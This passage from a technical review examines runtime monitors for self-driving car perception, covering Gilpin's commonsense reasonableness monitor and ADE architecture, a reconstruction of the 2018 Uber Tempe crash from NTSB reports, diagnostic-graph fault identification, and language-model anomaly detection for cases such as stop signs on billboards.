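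Such a link could easily get into ConceptNet, since some food comes from animals. Liu contrasts ConceptNet, which is meant for practical inferences about ordinary text, with Cyc, an older knowledge base designed for formal logical reasoning. About 1.25 million of ConceptNet's early assertions recorded only that two concepts were connected in some general way. Gilpin used the more specific IsA links, but she chained them as if each one held without exception. If the monitor followed only one link at a time, it would reject a hamburger crossing the street, but it would also reject a beagle if ConceptNet linked "beagle" only to "dog".

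Some of the constraints are also loose. The table allows a mailbox to grasp a pedestrian and a car to eat a tree. Gilpin also had to specify by hand that certain verbs, such as "kick" (PROPEL followed by MOVE), combine two acts. Her collaborator Jamie Macbeth has continued to work on this problem. *Novel Primitive Decompositions for Real-World Physical Reasoning* (Zhou, Duah and Macbeth, 2022) describes representations that break sentences down into complex combinations of primitives.

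### Logs, traffic rules and plans

The first version of the monitor could check only descriptions of scenes. *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019) presents a second version that can also check a vehicle's plans. Engineers can adapt this version to other subsystems by supplying new facts and rules.

This version converts its input into a log in RDF (Resource Description Framework), a web standard for storing facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. For "a wall crossing the street", the log contains an actor with the phrase "a wall", an object with the phrase "the street", and a MOVE act that connects them through the verb "cross". The rules are written in AIR, a language for reasoning about RDF data. The AIR reasoner records which facts and rules led to each conclusion, and a short program turns this record into a readable justification.

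For vehicle plans, Gilpin took the rules from the Massachusetts driving handbook. A script picked out sentences containing words such as "if", "then" or "because" and produced 221 candidate rules, of which she kept 90. Such rules also depend on location. Turning right at a red light is legal in Massachusetts but prohibited at most intersections in greater Boston.

A log for a plan records the vehicle's last state and next intended state, along with any pedestrians and the colour of the traffic light. The monitor rejects a plan to go on yellow because yellow means "stop if safe". It accepts a plan to wait at a green light if a pedestrian is in the road.

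Explicit rules can contain mistakes, but people can find them by reading the rules. Gilpin's thesis prints the rule about pedestrians twice. In the appendix, a car with a pedestrian in its path violates the safety policy. The main text reverses the outcomes, so the car complies only if a pedestrian is in its path. This is presumably an error in the printed text, but in working software it would be a dangerous bug.

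### How well it worked

Gilpin tested the monitor on 100 scene descriptions that she wrote herself, half of them reasonable and half unreasonable. Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, give its accuracy as 82%. The thesis breaks down the 18 mistakes by cause:

| | ConceptNet | Parser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable descriptions that the monitor rejected | 8 | 2 | 10 |
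| Unreasonable descriptions that it accepted | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The monitor had a recall of 84% and a specificity of 80%, so it raised a false alarm on one in five reasonable descriptions. Everyday traffic may be easier to judge than Gilpin's deliberately varied descriptions, but a car couldn't slow down for every false alarm even if the rate were much lower.

She also tested 24 vehicle actions, and the monitor judged all of them correctly. The actions covered every combination of four traffic-light states (red, yellow, green or no light), three motions (move forward, turn or stop) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. With so few combinations, a programmer could have written out the right answer for each. Gilpin considers the perfect score unsurprising, and Gilpin and Kagal expect that the more complex rules of a working vehicle may lower it.

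Both tests are several years old, and neither used a real perception system or planner. Gilpin wrote both the monitor and the test cases, though other people rated its justifications in a separate study. The tests show that the method can work on sentences like the ones she had in mind, but they don't measure how often it would catch errors on the road.

### Why such rules can catch a new error

The case for the monitor rests more on how the rules work than on these tests. None of its rules mentions mailboxes, and none describes a way for perception to go wrong. Slides by Gilpin give the rule for MOVE in logical form:

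(*x* hasProperty animate) ∧ (*x* locatedNear *y*) ⇒ (*x* MOVE *y*) isA REASONABLE

In words, it is reasonable for *x* to move with respect to *y* if *x* is animate and near *y*. A woman crossing the street meets both conditions, but a mailbox, a bench or a wall does not, because it is inanimate. The rule covers all three objects, although Gilpin didn't write it specifically for any of them.

The seven categories and five acts in the table above give 35 pairs of actor and act, and the constraints forbid 18 of them. Each forbidden pair rules out many descriptions. If ConceptNet linked 1,000 nouns to "object" and 50 verbs to MOVE, the constraint that objects don't move would cover 50,000 noun-verb combinations. To catch a moving mailbox, this monitor only has to class "mailbox" as an object, whereas a distance-based monitor would catch it only if the image looked unusual enough.

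The monitor can therefore detect a moving mailbox without prior examples, but Gilpin had to decide in advance that movement needs an animate actor. The monitor can catch errors involving objects that nobody considered, as long as the errors break one of its constraints. It has no constraint on size or number, so it would not reject a description for including a pedestrian twelve metres tall or 300 cyclists in one lane.

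### Gaps in the knowledge base

Knowledge from ConceptNet makes the rules general, but it also caused 14 of the 18 mistakes. Those mistakes involved descriptions that Gilpin wrote, presumably in mostly ordinary words. Roads also have things on them that a knowledge base may lack because they are new or have only a local name.

The code in Gilpin's thesis assigns a default category to a noun when its search finds no suitable link. If that category is "object", as a comment in the code suggests, the monitor would treat everything unfamiliar as unable to move. That would be right for a new type of traffic barrier, but the monitor would also reject a correct description of a rider on a new type of scooter if ConceptNet lacked the word for the rider, and a car most needs reliable descriptions of road users like this.

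Gilpin suggests replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score based on the distance between words in a language model's representation. This could reduce the effect of a missing link. But it would also partly return the monitor to measuring distance, because words that often appear together would count as close even when the combination makes no sense.

### Descriptions that are possible but false

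Even with a complete knowledge base, the monitor would miss errors that produce a plausible description or no description at all. If a camera picks up a life-size picture of a woman on the side of a bus, and perception reports "a woman crossing the street", the monitor accepts the description because women do cross streets. It would also accept "a man standing on the sidewalk" when the man is stepping into the road. If perception misses a pedestrian altogether, the monitor has no description to check.

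These errors are probably more common than reports of moving mailboxes. Gilpin states that she has not validated the monitor on machine-generated captions, such as those for COCO (Common Objects in Context), Microsoft's collection of everyday images. She explains that such captions often describe reasonable scenes but don't match the picture. A match is "much harder to enforce" than her rules, she says, and a monitor that never uses the image cannot check for one.

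The monitor checks only whether a description is possible, so it misses false descriptions of things that could happen. Its recall on real perception errors depends on how many of them produce impossible descriptions. The 100 descriptions can't show how many do, because all the unreasonable ones were deliberately made nonsensical.

Even when the monitor correctly rejects a description, it can't identify which part is wrong. In "a mailbox crosses the street", perception may have misidentified the object or its motion. The car can drive past a stationary mailbox, but if the "mailbox" is a person carrying a large box, a car that discarded the whole description could hit them. To decide which part to keep, the car needs other evidence, such as a lidar track of something moving, and Gilpin designed a further component to combine the outputs of several monitors.

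### Explicit knowledge in driving monitors since 2025

Several recent systems apply explicit rules to the car's behaviour, where violations are clearer. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that sits between a trained driving model and the vehicle. Its five rules come from established models of safe following distance and of cornering, and each reduces to a single limit on throttle, brake or steering. If a command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the closest safe one. It can therefore stop some dangerous commands even when nobody anticipated their cause. But it needs the positions of the other vehicles, and if those are wrong, a correct formula gives a wrong limit.

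*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns rules from the UK Highway Code into executable checks, much as Gilpin did with the Massachusetts handbook. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, converts the scene into true-or-false statements, and a reasoning program applies logical rules to them. The researchers use the results as feedback to train a driving model. The same checks could in principle run on the road, but if the vision-language model overlooked a pedestrian, it would produce a false statement that the reasoning program could not correct.

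Other work uses richer descriptions than a sentence. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) uses a graph to record the objects around the car and their spatial relations. A monitor compares this graph with a more abstract one that specifies which relations should hold. This approach suits properties such as keeping a vehicle in the correct lane. However, it still needs a method of comparing graphs that is suitable for use at runtime, which the paper leaves to future work.

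All of these systems must convert sensor data into symbols, and rules offer limited help with that step. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) discusses "reasoning shortcuts", in which a model satisfies its rules with concepts that have the wrong meaning. For example, a model that mistook every pedestrian for a red light would still obey a rule to stop for both. The paper is about models that learn under logical constraints, with driving as one example, but Gilpin's monitor has the same gap. In both cases, the knowledge constrains the concepts and not the raw input.

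*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) builds its rules from learned representations of sensor data instead of words, and combines these representations with logic about the order of events. Such a monitor doesn't have to look up each object in a dictionary, so it could avoid the hamburger problem. But its rules don't contain words like "animal" or "street", which makes it harder to produce the sort of justification that Gilpin wanted.

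Researchers are also trying to reduce the work of writing rules by hand. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) aims to translate task descriptions into formal knowledge automatically. One of its tasks is to check whether the labels on a road user or traffic light in dash-cam footage are consistent with one another. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead uses data to learn readable rules that describe when perception is unreliable. The rules are fuzzy, so a condition such as "heavy rain" can hold to a degree. Fuzzy rules come closer to the graded verdict Gilpin wanted, but rules learned from data will probably cover only the kinds of conditions found in that data.

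The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes work from 2020 which found that knowledge graphs for driving (networks of facts about road scenes) lacked commonsense knowledge. Adding some improved the numerical representations that a program learned from the graphs. This result is promising, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would catch more errors.

The closest recent relative of Gilpin's monitor does address descriptions that are possible but false. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) uses rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language, to check a vision model's labels for traffic lights and obstacles against the behaviour of nearby vehicles. A green light is possible, but if all the cars in front of it are waiting, that is a reason to doubt the label. The other drivers have presumably looked at the same light, so their behaviour gives the monitor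 evidence that doesn't come from the label it is checking.

These rules are also narrower than Gilpin's constraint on movement, which covers any object. They concern particular mistakes about traffic lights and obstacles, so those types of error were known in advance. The rules also apply only when the scene meets their conditions. On an empty road at night, for example, there are no other cars to contradict a wrong label. The paper measures the accuracy of its reasoning on frames that meet the conditions, and notes that the overall improvement depends strongly on how many such frames there are.

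*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) also uses consistency checks, but runs them only when the perception model is uncertain, which saves computation. It reports better classifications and aims to eventually reach 100% accuracy by adding commonsense reasoning to perception. Relying on uncertainty to trigger the checks makes that goal harder to reach, because a model can be confident and wrong. If the model confidently labelled a pedestrian crossing the street as a mailbox, the system would not check that label against the rule that mailboxes don't move.

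## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: finding the error when subsystems disagree

Gilpin designed an architecture called Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE) to combine the outputs of several reasonableness monitors. She tested it on a reconstruction of the 2018 crash, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman its sensors had detected more than five seconds before impact.

### What the car detected

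On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was following a test route through Tempe, Arizona. It was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, on a dry road with street lighting. A 49-year-old woman, whom Fortune (2018) identifies as Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

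The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, which came out two months later, gave a short outline. Radar and lidar registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact, and the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), revised several details and added a timeline from the car's own data:

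| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
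| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and from a goal assigned according to its label. For example, the goal assigned to a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to follow that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. Without earlier positions to calculate a speed from, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label lasted a moment longer, the software predicted that the object would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car.

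The software assigned no goal to unknown objects. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, it treated them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from their observed speed and only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB traces this to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. But operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. In the terms of ISO 21448, the specification was insufficient because the software's model of what people do left out jaywalking, a familiar event.

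### Why the car did not brake

The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. By then it could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for the rate of change in deceleration. The software treated any situation that required braking beyond these limits as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

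After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact. So 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The preliminary report had stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the computer was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

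These limits determine how early a monitor would have had to raise the alarm. Let *v* be the car's speed, *a* the maximum deceleration and *j* the maximum rate at which deceleration can build up. Braking reaches its maximum after *t* = *a*/*j* = 1.4 seconds, and the distance the car needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* − *jt*³/6 + (*v* − *jt*²/2)² / 2*a*

For *v* = 20 m/s this gives about 42 metres, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. To stop short of Herzberg within Uber's limits, the car therefore had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. A slightly later alarm could still have let the car slow down enough for her to get across.

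The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It also found that the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. This finding matters more for runtime monitoring because it means the system's own diagnostics had not detected anything wrong.

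### How ADE combines the evidence

Gilpin attributes the crash to failed communication between subsystems. Her remedy is based on human committees, in which members check one another's work and a supervisor settles disagreements. The version of ADE she applied to the crash has three subsystems: vision, lidar and "tactics", which covers braking, steering and power. She describes it as the minimal architecture needed to explain this crash and diagnose the errors in a later test.

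Because Uber's data were not public, Gilpin rebuilt the scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA could not show a pedestrian walking with a bicycle, so she added noise to the lidar data to make the detected object as long as a bicycle. She also entered the vision system's output by hand, as labels that switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Gilpin reports in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* that she repeated the simulated crash three times to make sure the results were consistent.

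ADE first turns each subsystem's output into a qualitative description. The vision labels are already words. For lidar, a program finds the edges of objects in the raw measurements and describes their size, position and movement. For tactics, another program summarises the car's recent motion, which in this case was fast and straight for ten seconds.

A reasonableness monitor then checked each description, much as the monitor in the previous section checked sentences. The vision monitor rejected the labels because it found no commonsense link between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, except that they can be in the same place. The lidar monitor accepted the description of a large moving object, and the tactics monitor accepted the car's motion. Each monitor also passed on its reasons as triples, such as (object, hasSize, large) and (object, moving, true). Their recommendations were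 to give vision's output less weight, avoid the lidar object, and let the car continue its current motion.

The recommendations conflict, since the car can't both carry on and avoid an object in its way. A component called the explanation synthesizer resolves the conflict with a list of priorities: passenger safety, then the passenger's feeling of safety, then comfort, then efficiency. Gilpin implemented only passenger safety. By her rule, the passenger is safe between two successive moments if the car keeps the same speed and direction and no object is a threat at either moment. An object *x* is a threat at moment *s* if it is moving, near the car and large:

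threat(*x*, *s*) ⇔ moving(*x*, *s*) ∧ near(*x*, *s*) ∧ large(*x*, *s*)

To test whether the passenger is safe, the synthesizer starts from that conclusion and works backwards to the statements that would have to be true. The result is a goal tree, in which each goal branches into the conditions it depends on. For every object and each of the two moments, one branch requires that

¬moving(*x*, *s*) ∨ ¬near(*x*, *s*) ∨ ¬large(*x*, *s*)

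One true alternative would have satisfied this clause. But the object in the lidar data was moving, near and large, so all three were false and the clause failed. The synthesizer then recorded the object as a threat and used this as the reason for favoring lidar over vision. It still counted the cameras' detection of something at that spot as evidence.

The final output begins with "The best option is to veer and slow down," followed by the explanation that the car is going too fast to stop suddenly, that vision is inconsistent, and that lidar provides a strong reason to avoid an object moving across the street.

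The advice to slow down is right, but the part about stopping is misleading because the car didn't need to stop suddenly. Gilpin sets the example about six seconds before impact. Even 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 110 metres away and could have stopped in that distance by braking steadily at about 1.8 m/s², a quarter of Uber's limit.

### Where the reconstruction differs from the crash

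Gilpin worked from the preliminary report, which attributes the changing labels to "the self-driving system software" without naming a sensor. She assigned them to vision and treated lidar as the reliable sensor. According to the timeline in the final report, every label after the first radar detection came from lidar. The car's forward camera recording doesn't show Herzberg until about two seconds before impact, by which time the label had already changed several times.

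Uber's software combined data from all three kinds of sensor to classify objects, so the labels may not have come from lidar alone. Still, the timeline gives no reason to single out the cameras. If ADE had received the labels that the NTSB reports, it would have had to discount the subsystem it relied on in the simulation.

The threat rule also depends on the source of its facts. Each time Uber's software relabelled Herzberg, it lost its estimate of her speed and usually treated her as stationary. With those tracks as input, ¬moving would have been true at 5.2, 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, so the rule would not have fired. It could have fired at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, when the software again predicted movement.

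ADE avoids this problem if it tracks lidar objects by position, whatever their labels. Uber made a similar change after the crash. According to the NTSB, the new software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it allows for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact, avoiding the collision. This supports Gilpin's view that the car already had enough information to avoid the crash. It also shows that engineers who knew about this error could remove it without a monitor.

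The definition of a threat is also too broad. It doesn't consider which way an object is moving, so a bus driving normally in the next lane counts as a threat because it is large, moving and near. In city traffic, the rule would flag threats almost constantly. It would also miss a truck parked across the lane, because the truck isn't moving, and perhaps a small child, who isn't large. The simulated scene didn't expose these problems because the other objects that lidar detected were smaller and didn't count as threats.

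This example doesn't fully demonstrate detection without prior examples, because Gilpin knew how the crash had happened when she chose the subsystems and wrote the threat rule. She also typed in the inconsistency that the vision monitor then found. The rule doesn't mention pedestrians, bicycles or changing labels, which counts in its favour, but a stronger test would be to fix the rules first and then run them on recordings of crashes that weren't used to design them.

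### Errors inserted into nuScenes

For a larger test, Gilpin used the small version of nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. People have labelled the objects in each frame and drawn a box around each one. The small version has 18,538 of these annotations. Curators had already removed mistakes from the data, so she added errors to it.

In each frame, Gilpin's program altered half the objects at random. It gave some the wrong label, such as "traffic cone" for a pedestrian, and changed the size of others by a random amount of up to two standard deviations. She ran the test ten times and averaged the results for each of three versions of ADE. One version had no synthesizer and reported every error that any subsystem found, another always preferred one arbitrarily chosen subsystem, and the full version used the safety priority.

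The first three columns of figures in the table come from her thesis. They add up to 100%, so the false positives and false negatives are shares of all annotations. The last two columns are calculated from the first three, assuming that exactly half the annotations contained errors.

| Version | Correct | False positives | False negatives | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
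| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 96.6% | 90.4% |

The safety priority cut wrong verdicts from about 2,670 per run to about 1,200. Always preferring one subsystem also caught more errors than having no synthesizer, but it raised slightly more false alarms. Only the safety priority improved both recall and specificity, so the rules did more than make ADE more likely to raise an alarm.

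These rates are still far from what a car would need. One of Gilpin's example frames contains 69 labelled objects. If all 69 were correct, ADE would raise six or seven false alarms on average, and a car processes many frames a minute.

The inserted errors were also easy for ADE to find, because changing a label often created a contradiction between two facts that the monitor could compare. When the program changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", it left the size alone, and the monitor reported that the cone was too tall. When it relabeled a car as a pedestrian, the monitor reported that the pedestrian was too wide and too deep. A real perception system that mistook a distant signpost for a person might also estimate a person's size, leaving nothing to contradict the label. The test also didn't include undetected pedestrians or detections of objects that weren't there.

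The random amounts used for size changes started at zero, so some of the "errors" must have been too small to matter or too small for any monitor to notice. Gilpin expects both false positives and false negatives to approach zero if the changes are much larger than two standard deviations. The 93.5% therefore depends partly on how large she made the errors.

She had hoped to test the monitor on real mistakes made by leading nuScenes algorithms, but most of those algorithms were not open source. Real mistakes would have been a much better test, since nobody would have chosen them to suit the monitor.

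The traffic cone example also shows how a correct alarm can lead to a dangerous response. ADE flagged the "cone" as too tall, but its explanation ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right." The object to the right was a real pedestrian, so a car that followed the explanation would have ignored a person. This contradicts Gilpin's principle, from the Uber example, that a doubtful label should not cancel the detection.

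### Locating the fault with a diagnostic graph

ADE needs someone to rank its priorities and write its rules. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) infer which components must be wrong from a set of consistency checks, some of which have failed. They separate fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which establishes where. They count a neural network's wrong answer as a fault even if the network runs exactly as programmed.

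Their method starts with a map of the perception system that shows its modules, what each one outputs, and which modules use those outputs. Every module and output has a list of failure modes, such as failing to detect an object or misclassifying one. Engineers then add diagnostic tests that check whether an output is plausible and agrees with others. A diagnostic graph links the results of these tests to the faults that could explain them. The method doesn't depend on how any module works internally, so it can cover both neural networks and conventional software.

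The simplest system that Antonante and colleagues describe has three modules. One lists the obstacles it detects with lidar, another lists those it detects with a camera, and a fusion module merges the two lists into a third. Suppose that a pedestrian is standing in the road and that three tests each compare a different pair of lists. A test fails if only one of its two lists contains the pedestrian, and passes otherwise. One of their methods then looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results.

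| Lists that omit the pedestrian | Lidar and camera | Lidar and fused | Camera and fused | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |
| Camera | Fail | Pass | Fail | Camera |
| Lidar | Fail | Fail | Pass | Lidar |
| Fused | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fused |
| Camera and fused | Fail | Fail | Pass | Lidar |
| All three | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |

If at most one list is wrong, each fault produces its own pattern and the method always finds it. But when the camera misses the pedestrian and the fusion module copies the mistake, the two wrong lists form a majority. The method then wrongly identifies lidar, the only module that found the pedestrian, as the source of the error. This could easily happen in practice because fusion gets its information from the camera, so their errors are not independent.

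The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose that *n* modules all compare their outputs, and *t* of them make the same mistake. The test results would look exactly the same if those *t* modules were right and the other *n* − *t* shared a mistake. The smallest explanation is correct only if the wrong modules are in the minority:

*t* < *n* − *t*, or *n* ≥ 2*t* + 1

Three modules are enough to identify one fault, but identifying two requires five. Antonante and colleagues connect their guarantees to an older theory about groups of processors that test one another. They define a system's diagnosability as the maximum number of faults it can always identify, which depends on how much redundancy it has. Real perception systems usually don't compare every output with every other, so their diagnosability also depends on which tests the engineers include.

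The paper also presents a probabilistic method that considers how likely each fault is. Suppose that the camera module misses 5% of pedestrians and that fusion copies half of those mistakes, while lidar misses only 0.1%. A fault in both the camera and fused lists would then occur in about 2.5% of cases, at least 25 times as often as a fault in lidar alone. For the fifth row of the table, a probabilistic method could correctly conclude that the camera and fusion were wrong, even though that explanation involves more faults. However, it would need good estimates of these rates, which engineers would normally get from past failures. Another method in the paper trains a graph neural network to predict faults, but this training also normally requires examples of earlier faults.

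Antonante and colleagues tested their methods by recreating several realistic failures of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator called LGSVL. Some of the methods were more accurate than common alternatives, and in realistic scenarios they gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident. The monitors typically ran in under five milliseconds. A car travelling at the speed of the one in Tempe would move about 10 centimetres in that time, so computing the diagnosis would add very little delay.

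This is a harder test than swapping labels in a dataset, because Apollo is a full driving system whose modules depend on one another. But the researchers still chose which failures to recreate, and the failure modes are listed in advance. The categories are broad, so "misclassification" covers a pedestrian labelled as a bicycle even if nobody has seen that mistake before. The method can therefore find new errors within a known category if some test compares the wrong output with a correct one.

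A diagnostic graph locates the fault more definitely than ADE does, but explains less about why it matters. It can show that the camera list is unreliable, but it doesn't describe the missed object as a threat. According to the paper, identifying the faulty output is more useful than identifying the faulty module on the road, where the car must decide what to trust. Designers and regulators would usually learn more from knowing which module was faulty.

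### Disagreement over time

In Tempe, the clearest contradictions were between labels at different moments, rather than between sensors. Using lidar data alone, the system labelled the pedestrian as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle in under three seconds. Antonante and colleagues extend their graphs to such cases by including outputs from different times. A test could then check whether an object has kept the same label, or whether it has moved in a way that fits its label.

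A monitor that raised an alarm the third time the label changed would have done so between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. This is early enough to stop the car within Uber's limits, which required braking to start at least 2.1 seconds before impact. In hindsight, this simple rule would have worked without commonsense knowledge or a model of threats.

Whether a monitor for unstable labels would be practical depends on how often labels change when nothing is wrong. Distant objects can be hard to classify, and their labels may switch several times before the car gets close enough to identify them. Uber had delayed emergency braking because of false alarms, and a monitor that braked for every unstable label could have brought that problem back. A better response might be to slow down slightly while keeping track of where the object has been, which would do little harm if the alarm turned out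 to be false.

### Errors that all the modules share

The main limit of cross-checking, shown in the last row of the table, is that every test passes if every module makes the same mistake. Adding modules helps only if their mistakes are at least partly independent.

Suppose that a lidar detector and a camera detector each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss one pedestrian in 10,000. But if half of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as another vehicle blocking the view of both sensors, both miss at least one in 200. That is at least 50 times as many, even though each detector still misses only 1%. Bogdoll's comparison of two lidar models had the same weakness.

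Comparing labels would not have revealed the error in the Tempe crash if every subsystem had made the same mistake. Suppose the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle from the start and never changed the label, and radar and the cameras had also reported a bicycle. The software would have predicted that she would follow the left lane, and neither a comparison of successive labels nor a cross-check between sensors would have found anything wrong. The changing labels made the error detectable, so a classifier that made the same mistake more consistently would have been harder to monitor. A test of her movement could still have helped, but only if it compared her actual positions with the predicted path.

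ADE's threat rule doesn't depend on disagreement between subsystems. It would have flagged a large object moving near the car even if all the labels had matched, but it would also have flagged every cyclist in the next lane. The rule can't help if no sensor detects the object.

Semantic anomalies are harder still, because all the modules can agree and be right. For the stop sign on a billboard, the camera detects a stop sign, lidar detects a solid surface in the same place, and more sensors would only confirm both readings.

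## Traffic lights on a truck and a stop sign on a billboard: language models as a source of commonsense

In 2021 the news site Futurism reported two strange mistakes by Tesla cars. In April it described a car that kept slamming on its brakes when it detected a stop sign on a billboard. In June it showed another car that encountered a truck carrying traffic lights. The lights were out of service, but the car's display showed a stream of them passing through the car.

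Accounts of the truck incident differ on what the car did. Elhafsi and colleagues write that Tesla's driver-assistance system disengaged, while Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe premature stops. Both groups agree that the software mistook the truck's cargo for working signals.

The objects in both scenes were familiar. An object detector draws a box around a traffic light and classifies what is inside. A light on a truck looks much like an unlit light at an intersection. The truck underneath shows that the light doesn't apply, but it lies mostly outside the box, and training may not teach the detector to use that evidence. According to Elhafsi and colleagues, common datasets such as BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, don't distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should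 ignore.

Gilpin's commonsense rules wouldn't catch these errors either. They cover what objects can physically do, and trucks can carry traffic lights just as billboards can show stop signs. To catch the errors, a monitor needs to know what signs and signals are for and when they don't apply. An engineer could add a rule that traffic lights on vehicles don't count, but only after someone had thought of that case. Elhafsi and colleagues instead used a language model, expecting its training text to cover many situations that nobody would think to list.

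### Asking what could mislead the car

Their monitor turns each camera image into phrases with an object detector, OWL-ViT, and puts the phrases into a prompt. The prompt assigns the language model the role of fault monitor for a self-driving car and has it answer four questions about each object:

- Do drivers commonly see this?
- Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
- Can the vehicle drive safely near it?
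- Can it make the vehicle do something unpredictable or unsafe?

The model then labels each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often improves the answer. Given a truck carrying a traffic light, the model wrote that the light was being transported and was not in its usual position, so it labelled the scene anomalous. It labelled an ordinary traffic light as normal.

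The model has no information about the particular car's software, so it can only estimate what might confuse a vision system in general. If the car already ignored lights on trucks, the alarm would be unnecessary.

### Results in simulation

Elhafsi and colleagues built 69 scenarios by hand in the CARLA simulator. Ten had ordinary stop signs and ten had ordinary traffic lights. In 16, the car passed a billboard or poster that showed a stop sign, and in 18 it came across a truck with a traffic light on it. In the other 15, there was an airplane, boat, elephant, robot or train in the next lane.

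A simple planner drove the car and obeyed every stop sign and traffic light that perception reported. The simulator's records supplied the real ones, and a second object detector looked for any others, including stop signs printed on billboards and traffic lights carried on trucks. The software determined a light's colour by counting its red, yellow and green pixels. The anomalies made the car stop in dangerous places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway.

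The researchers compared their monitor with two others. One applied the Mahalanobis distance described earlier to an object detector's features. The other, SCOD, estimates how uncertain a detector's output is by measuring how well the detector's training data determine that output. The table covers all 50 times an anomaly came into view. The false alarm rate is the share of anomaly-free moments that triggered an alarm.

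| Monitor | Billboards detected | Trucks detected | Strange objects detected | All anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with correct descriptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 21% |

The language model did much better than SCOD and Mahalanobis distance on billboards, which offered those two methods few cues. Some of their other detections had little to do with meaning. SCOD did fairly well on trucks partly because the simulated truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's perception often failed to recognise. Mahalanobis distance did best on the strange objects, which looked like cartoons.

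The comparison favours the language model in one respect, because its false-alarm rate was not held to the same limit. The researchers set the other monitors' thresholds to produce false alarms at 5% of moments in ordinary drives, but the language model raised them at 32%. Near ordinary traffic lights its rate was 46%, or about 55 false alarms a minute at two checks a second.

The lenient scoring described earlier also helped the language model. In the drives with anomalies, its false-alarm rate was 12%, and random alarms at that rate would catch about 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. But the Mahalanobis monitor had a false-alarm rate of 37% in the same drives and caught only 48% of the anomalies, so the scoring alone probably doesn't explain the language model's 92% detection rate.

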